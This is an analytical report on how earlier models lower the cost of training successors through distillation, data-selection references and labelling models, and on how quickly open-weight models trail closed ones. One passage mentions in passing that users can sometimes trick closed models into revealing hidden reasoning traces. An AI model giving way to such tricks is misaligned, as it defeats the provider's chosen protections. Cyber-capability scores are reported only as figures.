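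A developer whose compute budget must cover training the teacher, querying it and training the student should also choose a modestly sized teacher. In the paper's calculations, the best teacher size grew with the budget until the teacher was slightly larger than the student, then levelled off. Beyond that point it was better to train the teacher for longer, because each additional parameter adds compute to every query. For students below about 3 billion parameters and budgets below about 10²¹ FLOPs, most of the compute went into training the teacher. At budgets above 10²⁵ FLOPs, student training and teacher queries took about equal shares, and training the teacher took much less.

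These results concern loss on web text, and the teachers were trained on another part of the same web corpus as the students, so their data was no better. JEST's reference model was trained on a carefully filtered collection, which is probably why the compute saved in training a single successor could make up for the compute used to train the reference. The law also doesn't cover reasoning models, where the teacher may have found its methods through reinforcement learning and the student can learn them from the teacher's answers.

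### Distillation against reinforcement learning

The most widely quoted compute savings for reasoning come from Thinking Machines Lab. The lab estimated that distilling a reinforcement-trained model back into its base model took 50 to 100 times less compute than the reinforcement learning had, because distillation used fewer steps, shorter answers and smaller batches.

The lab's other estimate, a saving of 9 to 30 times, compares on-policy distillation with fine-tuning on more answers written by a teacher. Raising an 8-billion-parameter student from 60% to 70% on AIME 2024 took 1.7 × 10²⁰ FLOPs of on-policy distillation, split almost equally between student and teacher. By extrapolation, the same improvement would take 1.5 × 10²¹ FLOPs of further fine-tuning, about 9 times as much. Having a teacher write the answers would take another 3.4 × 10²¹ FLOPs, raising the ratio to about 30. Both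 methods started from a student already fine-tuned on 400,000 answers, which took 1.2 × 10²¹ FLOPs, including writing the answers. Adding this to both totals lowers the ratio from about 30 to a little over 4. None of these figures includes the compute used to train the teacher.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Unpacking the Compute Efficiency of Strong-to-Weak OPD against GRPO*, compared on-policy distillation with reinforcement learning at equal compute. For each token of an answer, reinforcement learning takes about 10 FLOPs per student parameter: two to generate the token, two to compute its probability again and six to train on it. On-policy distillation needs all of this plus two FLOPs per teacher parameter. For a student with 4 billion parameters and a teacher with 32 billion, the costs per token are

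- reinforcement learning: 10 × 4 billion = 40 billion FLOPs
- on-policy distillation: 40 billion + 2 × 32 billion = 104 billion FLOPs

Distillation therefore has to reach the same accuracy with less than 40% as many tokens. It generally failed to do so when the teacher was a finished Qwen3 model. On programming problems, reinforcement learning raised the 4-billion-parameter student's accuracy to 46.4% with 0.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs. Distillation from the 8-billion-parameter teacher peaked at 36.7% after 46 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs, and distillation from the 32-billion-parameter teacher peaked at 28.7% after 69 × 10¹⁸.

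Much of the extra compute went into long answers. In a maths run where the teacher was no larger than the student, the student's average answer passed 7,000 tokens by the ninth step, and 96% of the answers hit the length limit and were cut off. Under reinforcement learning, the same student's answers stayed between 1,000 and 1,500 tokens for about 55 steps and ended at 3,800. The students that wrote such long answers also tended to repeat themselves and drop the required answer format.

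Liu and colleagues expected distillation to do best on problems that the teacher usually solved but the student never did in 32 attempts. Reinforcement learning gets almost no reward on these problems, but it still gave better results on new problems of the same kind. The teacher helped more on separate competition problems, but only in the experiments where it had done badly on the training problems. Students seem to have picked up some general habits from the teacher that had little to do with the training problems.

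The main experiments used eight answers per question for both methods, but distillation from an outside teacher can learn from just one. With one answer per question, it did beat reinforcement learning at equal compute on maths, but it had no advantage on programming or on mixtures of subjects.

These results may not be final. The Qwen teachers wrote about 12,000 tokens per answer on competition problems, while most training runs stopped the student at 7,168, which may have put distillation at a disadvantage. However, distillation also failed in runs with a limit of 16,384 tokens. Counting FLOPs also overstates the chip time needed for the teacher's scoring, because chips process a finished answer much more efficiently than they generate one. Thinking Machines Lab estimates that its ninefold saving in FLOPs would be closer to 18-fold in chip-hours. Alibaba's tenfold saving in chip-hours with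 Qwen3 still stands for its own models and training system, but it doesn't seem to carry over reliably to other combinations of student and teacher.

Few other researchers have made the comparison in FLOPs. Liu and colleagues used an AI model to go through 406 recent papers on on-policy distillation. In 70 of them, researchers compared reinforcement learning with distillation from a separate teacher at least as large as the student. In three of those 70, they claimed that distillation needed less compute, but they measured compute in other units, such as chip-hours.

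### The fifty-fold saving

Liu and colleagues found a fifty-fold reduction in training compute when a model learned from a later version of itself. They first trained a 4-billion-parameter base model with reinforcement learning, which took 10.1 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs to reach 33.9% on a set of maths competitions. They then started again from the original base model, using the finished version as its teacher. It reached the same score after 0.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs with one answer per question, or 1.6 × 10¹⁸ with eight, a sixfold reduction.

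Thinking Machines Lab calculated its figure of 50 to 100 times the same way, so the two groups agree about the marginal compute. Counting the earlier model, the total is 10.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs, slightly more than reinforcement learning alone, and the student gains an ability that the teacher already had.

This kind of distillation becomes useful when no single teacher has all the skills the developer wants. Liu and colleagues trained one copy of the base model on maths and another on programming, using 10.7 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs in total. They then distilled both into a single student, with each specialist scoring the answers in its own subject. This took another 0.55 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs, and the student matched both specialists. To reach the same average score, this method needed 42% less compute, including the specialists' training, than reinforcement learning on the two subjects together. With four subjects,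 the saving was 31.6%. According to Liu and colleagues, the developers of DeepSeek-V4 and Kimi K3, two large Chinese models, also combine specialists this way but haven't published a comparison at equal compute.

Here, training the teachers saves more than it costs even though they are used for only one student, which Busbridge and colleagues found impossible in pretraining. The teachers are specialists that all start from the base model the student needs anyway, so pretraining happens only once. Training them separately also allows different settings for each subject. But the evidence comes from a 4-billion-parameter model, and savings at the scale of DeepSeek-V4 could be quite different.

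Even a teacher that needs no training of its own can make a run take longer. In self-distillation, the teacher is the student model with extra hints that it won't have after training. Zhong, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *More Methods, Better Agents?*, compared ten such methods with plain reinforcement learning on household tasks, science experiments, web searches and online shopping, using 12,124 chip-hours in all. In 112 of the 120 comparisons, the self-distillation method took more training time than reinforcement learning, and in 58 of those it also scored lower. Only two methods had a higher average score, and they took 17% and 19% more time. On the household tasks, one of the two succeeded 68% of the time after the full number of steps, compared with 58% for reinforcement learning. When given only as much training time as reinforcement learning had needed, it succeeded 38% of the time.

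### How far back to count

The totals above include only the first predecessor, which usually had predecessors of its own. JEST's best reference was trained partly on captions generated by Google's PaLI, so the 12.5% should strictly include a share of PaLI's training, and of the training of any models that helped to train PaLI. Besides the OpenAI reference, DRRho depends on another pretrained model, which had already selected the successor's 192 million training pairs. Neither the 376 hours nor the 6,356 includes that model's training.

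Averaging handles such a chain fairly well. Let s₀ be what the successor's own run costs, s₁ the training cost of its predecessor and s₂ that of the predecessor before it. If n₁ successors share the first predecessor, and n₂ models of that generation share the earlier one, the full cost is

s₀ + s₁/n₁ + s₂/(n₁ × n₂) + …

Suppose the successor's run costs 5, its predecessor cost 100, and the model before that cost 1,000. If 50 models directly share the cost of each earlier model, the successor's share is 100/50 = 2 for its predecessor and 1,000/(50 × 50) = 0.4 for the model before that. Its full cost is 5 + 2 + 0.4 = 7.4. Older models add less to the total as long as, with each step back, the number of models sharing the cost grows faster than the cost itself. A predecessor shared by only one or two models can't be ignored this way, however old it is.

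Each project's share of the earlier model's cost depends on how many projects use that model, and this number keeps changing. The first team to use a new open-weight model has a full cost close to that of training the model, and its share falls with every later project, even though its own run hasn't changed. Many earlier models were also trained for reasons other than helping later projects. A company may have trained one to sell access to it, and its customers may already have paid for the training. Assigning later projects a share of that cost is then a convention, and a research group could reasonably set the share at zero.

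An average also doesn't show what would happen if the predecessor were missing. In the example, the oldest model adds only 0.4 to the successor's full cost, but if it didn't exist and nothing could replace it, the first developer to need it would have to pay the whole 1,000 to train it.

For questions about dependence, the cost of the cheapest replacement is therefore a better guide than an average. That cost also depends on which other models disappear at the same time. The team with eight chips could swap one open-weight base model for another in an afternoon, but if there were none of that size, it would have to pretrain its own. The choice of which runs to count also matters for legal thresholds based on training compute, because a rule that counts only the final run would put s1 at seven chip-hours.

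## How capable the earlier model must be

The cost of replacing a missing earlier model depends on how good the replacement has to be. The most direct way to measure this is to weaken the earlier model, keep the rest of the training run the same, and see how much worse the successor performs. A reference model that only scores data can be much weaker than the successor it helps train. A teacher usually has to be better than its student at something, but it can also be too strong for that student.

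### Weak reference models

Wei and colleagues trained the same image–caption model on the same 192 million pairs with the help of three different earlier models. These score 63.3%, 76.2% and 81.4% on ImageNet. The researchers used each of them as a reference for weighting the data, as a teacher to imitate, and as both at once. Without any help, the successor scored 67.37%. With help, it scored:

| Role of the earlier model | 63.3% model | 76.2% model | 81.4% model |
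|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 68.84 | 69.19 | 68.69 |
| Teacher | 67.33 | 69.15 | 68.85 |
| Both | 68.84 | 69.50 | 69.25 |

The weakest model helped about as much as the strongest when used as a reference, and the half-point spread between the three models may be chance. On the broader set of 38 tests, the strongest reference raised the average by only 0.05 points, compared with 0.5 for the weakest. But the weakest model didn't improve results when used as a teacher. The three models also differ in size and training data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of strength.

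The arithmetic of the learnability score explains part of the result. Suppose a weak reference has a loss that is higher than a strong one's by the same amount c on every example. Every score then falls by c, which leaves the ranking unchanged. The exponential weights don't change either, because the factor exp(−c/τ) cancels:

exp((sᵢ − c)/τ) / Σ exp((sⱼ − c)/τ) = exp(sᵢ/τ) / Σ exp(sⱼ/τ)

A weak reference does harm only where its extra loss is uneven. If its loss were higher by the same amount on all three passages in the earlier example, the proof step would still get 77% of the weight. But if it predicted the proof step as poorly as the successor does, with a loss of 3.0, the step's score would drop to zero and its weight to 31%, slightly less than that of the random serial number. So the reference only has to be good at whatever the successor should learn next.

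The earlier model doesn't need more data than the successor either. Wei and colleagues trained the weaker reference themselves, on only 9 million of the 12 million pairs in the successor's data set, and it let them use a quarter less data.

Huang, Bilkhu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Sample Utility for Efficient Data Selection by Mimicking Model Weights*, cut a reference's training data much further. Their method, Grad-Mimic, never runs the reference on the data and compares parameters instead. At each step, it finds the direction in which the successor's parameters θ would have to move to reach the reference's. It then scores each example by how far training on it would push the successor that way:

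score = ⟨−gᵢ, θ(reference) − θ⟩ / ‖θ(reference) − θ‖

Here gᵢ is the example's gradient, and −gᵢ is the change to the parameters that would lower the loss on that example fastest. Grad-Mimic turns the scores into exponential weights, as with learnability. It uses only one late layer of the network, so it adds very little compute, but the successor and the reference must have the same architecture.

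Huang and colleagues trained an image–caption model on about 10 million unfiltered pairs from the web. Its average score on 38 tests was 13.1% without a reference model and 14.6% with a public reference model trained on more than a billion pairs. With a weaker reference trained on 3.5 million pairs, 372 times fewer, the score was 14.0%, so the weaker reference gave three fifths of the gain. But changing only the temperature moved the score with the strong reference between 13.3% and 14.6%, a wider range than the difference between the two references. The resulting models were also very poor, scoring 2.6% on ImageNet with either reference.

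Another of their experiments suggests a larger loss. They fine-tuned an image classifier on photographs, half of which had wrong labels. Accuracy was 74.4% without a reference. Weighting the images by learnability raised it to 76.1% when the reference had been trained on the full training set. When the reference had been trained only on a smaller, correctly labelled held-out set, accuracy rose to 75.1%, a gain less than half as large.

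### Why a better model can be a worse reference

A model's test scores are a poor guide to its value as a reference. Evans and colleagues trained four references for JEST, their batch-selection method, on differently filtered subsets of one image–caption collection. The most loosely filtered subset had about a billion pairs, two moderately filtered ones had about 300 million each, and the most strictly filtered had 100 million. Stricter filtering produced weaker models, but these were more useful as references. The successor's average score rose by 0.3 points with the loosely filtered reference, by 1.5 with the moderately filtered ones and by 2.7 with the strictest.

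Evans and colleagues then kept the most strictly filtered set and varied only how long the reference trained on it, from 250 million to 3 billion examples. This time better references produced better successors, until the reference had gone through the data about ten times and stopped improving. So a reference should learn its data well, but how well that data was filtered matters more than the reference's test scores. A model trained on careless captions presumably learns to predict those too, so its losses separate good pairs from bad ones less clearly.

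A reference can also fail because it finds different examples hard. Li, Song and Wang (2026), in *Loss-Guided Pretraining Data Selection for Time-Series Foundation Models*, studied models that forecast sequences of measurements such as weather and traffic records. A reference computed its loss once on every stretch of data. In each source, the researchers then dropped the tenth with the lowest loss, as too easy, and the tenth with the highest, as probably unpredictable. They tested this on two families of forecasting models, Chronos-Bolt and Moirai, using references from inside and outside each family. The table shows the successor's forecasting error relative to that of a simple seasonal rule, so lower is better:

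| Reference used for selection | Chronos-Bolt successor | Moirai successor |
|---|---|---|
| None, all data kept | 0.796 | 1.017 |
| Smallest model tested from the same family | 0.777 | 1.003 |
| Larger model from the same family | 0.786 | 1.005 |
| TimesFM, from another family | 0.786 | 1.022 |

Small references did at least as well as larger ones from the same family, because they ranked the data almost identically, with correlations of about 0.98 for Chronos-Bolt and 0.99 for Moirai. TimesFM's ranking had a correlation of 0.83 with a Chronos-Bolt model's, and its selection worked for that model. Its correlation with a Moirai model's ranking was only 0.25, and its selection for that model was no better than dropping a fifth of the data at random. The researchers suspect that different training losses are the cause. TimesFM's loss measures how far its forecasts miss, while Moirai's depends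 on the probability it gave to the actual outcome, so the two can rank uncertain stretches of data differently. Nearly all language models train on cross-entropy, so such mismatches may be rarer among them.

### How strong a labelling model has to be

Rating web pages takes a more capable model than computing a loss on them, because the model has to follow written instructions. *Judging Quality Across Languages* shows roughly how large a model must be to do this. The researchers had people rate 511 English web pages using the FineWeb-Edu instructions, with three ratings per page, then had 12 open-weight models with 3 to 72 billion parameters rate the same pages in 35 translations. The ratings from the smallest model, a Llama with 3 billion parameters, matched the human ratings much less closely than those from any other model. A substantial share of its answers were invalid, meaning they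 weren't whole numbers from 0 to 5. The 8-billion-parameter Llama also gave a noticeable share of invalid answers, while the three models the researchers went on to use, with 24 to 70 billion parameters, gave few or none.

Above that level, a model's size is a poor guide to how well it ranks pages. Judging by the significance levels the paper reports, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters ranked the pages slightly more like the human raters than Qwen2.5 with 72 billion did, in both their best and their worst languages.

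In *Repetition over Diversity*, Aynetdinov, Haller and Akbik (2026) found that training on the best-rated pages of a rival corpus, Aleph-Alpha-GermanWeb, gave worse results than training on random pages. They attribute this to the smaller models that had labelled and classified the rival's pages. They trained models with 350 million parameters on 100 billion tokens of German web text and averaged their scores on six tests. Random pages gave 34.4, the rival's best-rated pages gave 33.1, and the researchers' own strictest selection, repeated 3.6 times, gave 39.2.

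The researchers didn't test this explanation by changing the labelling model, and other differences could also explain the result. The rival's pages averaged 296 tokens, compared with 786 for random pages and 1,150 for the researchers' own selection. The rival's filter rated grammar and style, while the researchers' filter also looked for facts and clear explanations. There is therefore good evidence that models of around 3 billion parameters are too weak for this work, but little evidence that very large ones are worth the extra compute.

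### When a teacher is too strong

In Wei and colleagues' experiment, the 81% teacher's student scored slightly lower on ImageNet than the 76% teacher's student, and only 0.3 points higher on the broader tests. Sometimes a better teacher produces a clearly worse student, an effect researchers call the *capacity gap*.

The distillation law that Busbridge and colleagues fitted shows how this can happen. It splits the student's loss into the teacher's loss and a shortfall, the amount by which the student fails to match the teacher. As the teacher improves, its own loss falls but the shortfall grows. With invented numbers:

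| Teacher's loss | Shortfall | Student's loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2.6 | 0.05 | 2.65 |
| 2.3 | 0.15 | 2.45 |
| 2.0 | 0.55 | 2.55 |

If the teacher's loss falls by a small amount δ and the shortfall grows by r × δ, the student's loss falls by δ × (1 − r). Once r passes 1, every further improvement in the teacher makes the student worse. The shortfall shrinks as the student gets larger or trains for longer, so a larger student can usually benefit from a better teacher.

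A likely reason for the shortfall is that strong teachers make distinctions that a small student can't reproduce, and training on these displaces simpler patterns that the student could have learned. In reasoning, a strong teacher may also tend to produce long solutions that a small student can't complete. This may be why the student in Liu and colleagues' programming runs reached a lower peak score with the 32-billion-parameter teacher than with the 8-billion-parameter one.

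For the team with eight chips, a moderately stronger model from the same family as its base model may therefore be a better teacher than the strongest model available. It also takes less compute to run.

### Students that overtake their teachers

A student that only imitates its teacher has little reason to overtake it. Yu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation*, get around this by having the student learn from the difference between two small models. They start with a Qwen model of 4 billion parameters and a copy of it that has been through reinforcement learning. Their student is a Qwen model with 8 billion parameters. At each token, they build an artificial teacher in three steps:

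1. Run a frozen copy of the 8-billion-parameter model and both small models on the text so far.
2. Subtract the untrained small model's logits from the trained one's, which leaves the change that reinforcement learning made.
3. Multiply this difference by a strength α and add it to the large model's logits.

A logit is the logarithm of a probability plus a constant that is the same for every token. Adding logits therefore multiplies probabilities, and the artificial teacher gives token v a probability proportional to

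p(large) × [p(small, trained) / p(small, untrained)]^α

Suppose the large model gives a correct step and a flawed one a probability of 0.5 each. Reinforcement learning has raised the small model's probability for the correct step from 0.3 to 0.6 and lowered it for the flawed step from 0.7 to 0.4. With α = 1, multiplying the large model's probabilities by these ratios gives 0.5 × 2 = 1 for the correct step and 0.5 × 0.57 = 0.29 for the flawed one. The artificial teacher therefore gives the correct step a probability of 1/1.29, or 0.78, which is higher than the large model or either version of the small model gave it. The student then learns from this teacher by ordinary on-policy distillation.

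Yu and colleagues trained the student for 100 steps, with one small expert for maths and another for programming. These are average scores on four maths competitions and three programming tests:

| Model | Maths | Programming |
|---|---|---|
| Small model before reinforcement learning | 14.9 | 54.8 |
| Small model after reinforcement learning | 48.8 | 61.5 |
| Student before training | 17.0 | 57.6 |
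| Student after distillation from the trained small model | 46.5 | 58.7 |
| Student after distillation from the artificial teacher | 51.8 | 60.9 |

With plain distillation, the student scored below its teacher in both maths and programming. With the artificial teacher, it scored above the small expert in maths but not in programming. When Yu and colleagues combined both skills in a single student, the results were similar, at 52.1 in maths and 61.1 in programming.

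"Weak-to-strong" here refers mainly to model size. The small maths expert scored 48.8 when the student scored 17.0, so the student was learning from a model far better at the task. Most of the new ability came from reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Another team had already done that training on the small model, where it is cheaper.

A harder version of the experiment used no expert, only the difference between the 4-billion-parameter model and one with 0.6 billion parameters. Both models are worse than the student, but the student's maths average still rose from 17.0 to 23.0 and its programming average from 57.6 to 58.8. The idea is that the change from a very small model to a small one is in roughly the same direction as the change from a large model to a still better one.

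However, the student may already have had some of this ability. Alibaba had distilled its smaller Qwen3 models from a much larger one, and Yu and colleagues trained and tested the student with its reasoning mode switched off. Part of the improvement could therefore come from the student learning to use skills it already had in reasoning mode when that mode was off. A student that had never learned from a stronger model would be a better test.

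Other successors overtake their predecessors by also learning from another source. The image–caption models of Wei and colleagues and of Evans and colleagues learned far more from human data than they could have learned from their reference models, which only affected how much each image–caption pair counted in training.

The page classifiers in *Judging Quality Across Languages* learned only from larger models' ratings, yet they agreed with people slightly better than those models did. The paper attributes this to the classifiers' ability to give fractional scores and to the strong, already trained embedding model they were built on. Training on half a million ratings probably also averaged out any random mistakes by the larger models, which a small classifier can't learn because they don't depend on anything on the page. It would still learn any consistent bias, such as a preference for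 an encyclopaedic style.

### What could replace the earlier model

A particular reference model is usually replaceable, since the team can download another or train a small one on well-chosen data. Selecting data without any earlier model is harder, and how much performance suffers depends on what the model would have contributed. Huang and colleagues compared several filters on about 100 million image–caption pairs. The average score was 25.4% without a filter and 26.8% when they kept the 30% of pairs that Grad-Mimic rated highest. Simple human rules about caption length, image size and language did about as well, at 26.7%. Such rules can remove obvious junk, but they can't check whether a caption describes its image. Keeping the 30% of pairs whose image and caption matched best according to an OpenAI model gave 32.1%.

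A **labelling model** saves resources. *Judging Quality Across Languages* compared filters taught by three large models with hand-written rules for filtering a multilingual web corpus. Across 13 languages, the taught filters raised final test results by 7.2% in relative terms while keeping 16% less text than the rules. With a looser threshold, they raised results by 4.6% and kept 5% more text.

People could label the pages instead, but it would be slow. At a minute per page, rating the 460,000 pages behind FineWeb-Edu would take about 7,700 hours, or roughly four years of full-time work. The raters would also need training, since some raters in the multilingual project's pilot misunderstood the written instructions. A company could afford this for one corpus in one language, but the team with eight chips could not.

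A teacher model comes closest to being necessary when the student is small and the skill is long reasoning. DeepSeek's large base model learned to reason at length through reinforcement learning alone, but its smaller models didn't. A developer with enough chips therefore doesn't need a teacher, though using one saves resources.

Human solutions are a poor substitute for the earlier model's output because people mostly publish only the finished argument, and Ren and colleagues' model gained very little from such tidy solutions. To replace that output, people would also have to write down their false starts and checks, which would take thousands of tokens for each problem.

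A model can train on its own text instead of a teacher's, but the training still needs a way to separate right answers from wrong ones. In one version of Yu and colleagues' method, the pair of small models is two copies of the same model, one given a correct hint and the other a wrong hint. This removes the need for a trained expert, but the correct hints have to come from known solutions. Rewarding a model's most common answer removes the need for known solutions too, as long as the model is already usually right.

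Whether training needs an earlier model as a **grader** depends on the task. A rule is enough to check problems with short known answers, but open-ended work needs either a model or human judges, who would have to read many attempts at every problem throughout the run.

The downloaded base model is the hardest predecessor for the team to replace, at least for a 7-billion-parameter maths model. For smaller goals, good data selection can make pretraining from scratch affordable. Aynetdinov and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter German model on 200 billion tokens, making about seven passes through their most strictly selected data. It averaged 44.1 on their German tests. Google's Gemma 3 and Meta's Llama 3.2 of the same size averaged 39.8 and 37.9, after training on 2 trillion and 9 trillion tokens respectively. After fine-tuning on instructions, the German model and Gemma both answered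 about 31% of questions correctly.

That run takes about 1.2 × 10²¹ FLOPs, which the team's eight chips could do in under a week at the efficiency of the Olmo 3 run. The comparison favours the German model, because the others were trained on many languages and German was only a fraction of their data. The project also avoided one earlier model but still depended on others, because its training data came from classifiers that relied on larger multilingual models to judge pages.

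## How capability reaches developers without frontier resources

Like the German project, most teams without frontier resources depend partly on what richer developers release or sell.

*Capability diffusion*, the spread of an ability between developers, requires the new developer to have a model with that ability that it can run, keep and retrain without anyone's permission. A company that checks proofs through an API is only using a model, while one that downloads an open-weight model has a copy that nobody can take back.

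Stealing a model's weights gives the thief the same control, but the ability isn't transferred through training. Toner (2026) notes in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* that a stolen file of several terabytes contains the whole model, while distillation only lets a follower speed up or skip some phases of building its own. In independent rediscovery, a follower develops the ability through its own research. Rediscovery is hard to separate from diffusion in practice, because even people who never query a new frontier model can learn from it that an ability is possible. For example, DeepSeek's V3-Base learned to reason at length from reinforcement learning alone, but OpenAI had released o1 a few months earlier.

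### The argument in four premises

The argument that cheap training spreads capabilities needs all of these premises:

1. A predecessor lowers the marginal cost of training a model with a given ability.
2. Followers can get hold of a suitable predecessor.
3. The abilities that pass to the successor include ones that matter.
4. Without a predecessor, followers would get those abilities much later.

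The savings from distillation can disappear when compute is measured carefully. Liu and colleagues found that distillation from an outside teacher usually took more compute than reinforcement learning to reach the same accuracy. But both methods started from a downloaded base model, which provides the largest saving, so this result casts doubt on the savings from teachers more than on the savings from earlier models in general.

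Developers without frontier resources may not have access to the models most worth learning from, because those models are closed. The providers forbid customers from using the models' outputs to train competing models. The models that anyone can download are older and often too large for a small team to run.

It is also unclear whether the important abilities transfer to student models. Gudibande and colleagues found that models trained on ChatGPT's outputs copied its tone but not its knowledge, and later successes in teaching student models to reason have mostly involved problems with checkable answers. A student model might do well on those problems and still fail at long, unsupervised work.

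Finally, followers might have reached the same capabilities anyway, only a little later, through cheaper chips and their own research. Toner thinks distillation is unlikely to be the main reason Chinese developers are so close behind American ones.

### Four ways to reach a predecessor

The premise about access depends on the channel, and the channels make very different demands:

| Channel | Money | Skill | Hardware |
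|---|---|---|---|
| Downloadable weights | Free to download, but chips cost money | Running and retraining models | One gaming card for a small model, dozens of data-centre chips for the largest |
| API answers | A fee for every token | Writing prompts and checking answers | None for the teacher |
| Public data sets | Free to download | Running a training job | Little for fine-tuning, a great deal for pretraining |
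| Chains of open models | The same as for downloadable weights | The same as for downloadable weights | The same as for downloadable weights |

**Downloadable weights** are the most useful, because the same file can serve as a base model, a reference, a teacher or a grader. The main obstacle is memory. The *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, describes the company's best model as "3T-class", meaning about 3 trillion parameters. Even heavily compressed, to half a byte per parameter, the weights take up 1.5 terabytes. An H100 GPU has 80 gigabytes of memory, so it would take 19 of them just to hold the model.

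Retraining a model takes far more memory than running it. The usual training method keeps about 16 bytes for every parameter, which covers the parameter itself, its latest correction and some running averages. Eight H100s can therefore retrain a model of at most 40 billion parameters this way. Methods that adjust only a small part of the model raise this limit, but a small team will normally retrain a small model and rent a large one as its teacher.

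Small models have become better starting points because their developers spend more on training them. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, training data per active parameter in these models has grown 3.1-fold each year since 2022. By August 2025, recent models had trained on about 20 times more data per parameter than makes the best use of compute, according to a well-known 2022 rule. Developers could have reached a lower loss for the same money by training a larger model on less data. But the extra training produces a better model at a size that others can afford to run, and they can download it without paying for that training.

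**API answers** need the least equipment. At an assumed price of $10 per million tokens, 1,000 solutions of 5,000 tokens each would cost $50, and 4.3 billion tokens, the amount DeepSeek used to train R1's students, would cost $43,000. Many companies could afford that. But CNAS notes that many American developers hide their models' reasoning traces, although users can sometimes trick a model into revealing them. Ren and colleagues' experiments showed that a student learns little from solutions without these traces. An open-weight model that is some months old may well be a better teacher of reasoning than the best closed one. Closed models can still invent problems, rate web pages and grade answers, because these tasks don't require the hidden traces.

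**Public data sets** such as FineWeb-Edu save developers from having to run an earlier model, but developers still have to pay for pretraining. The best training data is also harder to get than the best weights. Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, distinguishes open-weight families such as Qwen, DeepSeek and Kimi from open-source ones such as Olmo and SmolLM, whose developers also publish the training data and code. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examines 16 notable open releases and finds that none includes the full data recipe that the formal definition of open source requires. Other developers can therefore start from a strong open-weight model, but they usually can't reuse its training data.

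In a **chain**, one follower's open model becomes the next follower's predecessor. Only the first company needs access to the closed model. CNAS argues that once one Chinese developer has absorbed an American model's abilities, others can freely distil from that developer's model. Blocking the second company's API account would then achieve little.

Some capability is probably lost at each link in a chain. None of DeepSeek's distilled models matched R1, though they were all much smaller. Each link also takes time, since a follower has to train and publish its model before the next one can start. But followers can add their own data and reinforcement learning, so the last model in a chain isn't necessarily the weakest.

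Followers can therefore get an earlier model to build on fairly easily, as long as they don't need the newest one or its hidden reasoning. How much they lose by using an open model depends on how far it lags behind the newest.

### The lag between closed and open-weight models

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the time from the day a model's weights became public back to the first day a publicly available closed model had scored at least as well. The scores come from a single index by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models.

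| Open-weight model | Weights published | Lag on that day |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | July 2024 | 71 days |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 130 days |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI) | July 2026 | 95 days |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot AI) | November 2026 | 64 days |
| Ergo (Amazon) | December 2026 | 175 days |

These lags are measured at release, when they are smallest. A published model doesn't change, so its lag grows by a day every day. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind at release and 93 days behind by 3 December, when it still led the open-weight models with a score of 337, compared with 368 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. If the next open-weight leader comes out 100 days after K3.1 Pro did, the lag will have reached 164 days by then and averaged 114 days over that period.

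That is close to the four-month average that Epoch AI found on its own capabilities index for the first five months of 2026. The gap in scores was about the same as the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In October 2025, Epoch AI had estimated an average lag of three months. The difference is too small to show that followers are falling further behind, but it gives no sign that they are catching up.

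Mozilla's estimate uses data from METR, a research group that measures the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. Open models reach a given task length about 4.4 months after closed ones. Closed models' task length doubles every 5.5 months, so they can handle tasks 2^(4.4/5.5) = 1.74 times as long as open models can. In the same fit, open models' task length doubles every 3.9 months, so they would catch up in about 11 months if both trends continued. Epoch AI's averages make that forecast look doubtful.

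Averages over many subjects can also hide a large gap in one of them. Kimi K3 was only about three months behind on Raschka's measure. But in a joint British and American assessment of hacking ability, it scored 32.2%, while the top American models averaged 76.2% (Shen, 2026, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gives results for ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack.

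Other tests of hacking put the lag at four to seven months. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) compared GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, with earlier closed models. On short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched models released four months earlier, and on simulated attacks against whole networks it matched one released almost seven months earlier. AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months for most of 2025. Lee and Barry (2026), in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found a lag of six to seven months for GLM-5.3, the next version.

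In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported results on three new, better-defended networks. Kimi K3.1 Pro did about as well as Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model from June, and AISI concluded that the gap had broadly held.

All these comparisons measure the lag from the date a closed model becomes publicly available. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, so the lag behind the first developer to have an ability could be longer. For developers looking for a teacher model, though, the public date is what matters, because outsiders can't query a private model.

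### Why cheaper training need not close the gap

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain how abilities can keep spreading while the leaders stay ahead. They write a model's performance as

performance = f(money spent on training compute)

As chips get cheaper and algorithms improve, a given level of performance costs less, which Pilz and colleagues call the *access effect*. In one of their examples, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. A given amount of money also buys better performance. They call this the *performance effect*, and it benefits the leading developers too.

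Pilz and colleagues don't commit themselves to a particular curve, but a simple one illustrates both effects. Suppose performance is the base-10 logarithm of efficiency times money, and some valuable or dangerous ability appears at level 5:

| Efficiency | Leader, spending 10,000 | Company, spending 100 | Individual, spending 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| 10 | **5** | 3 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 7 | **5** | 3 |
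| 100,000 | 9 | 7 | **5** |

Everyone reaches level 5 eventually, but the leader stays 2 points ahead of the company throughout. If performance above 7 were impossible or useless, the company would catch up in the last row. Pilz and colleagues give handwritten digit recognition as a real example of such a ceiling, since classifiers passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s and could improve little further.

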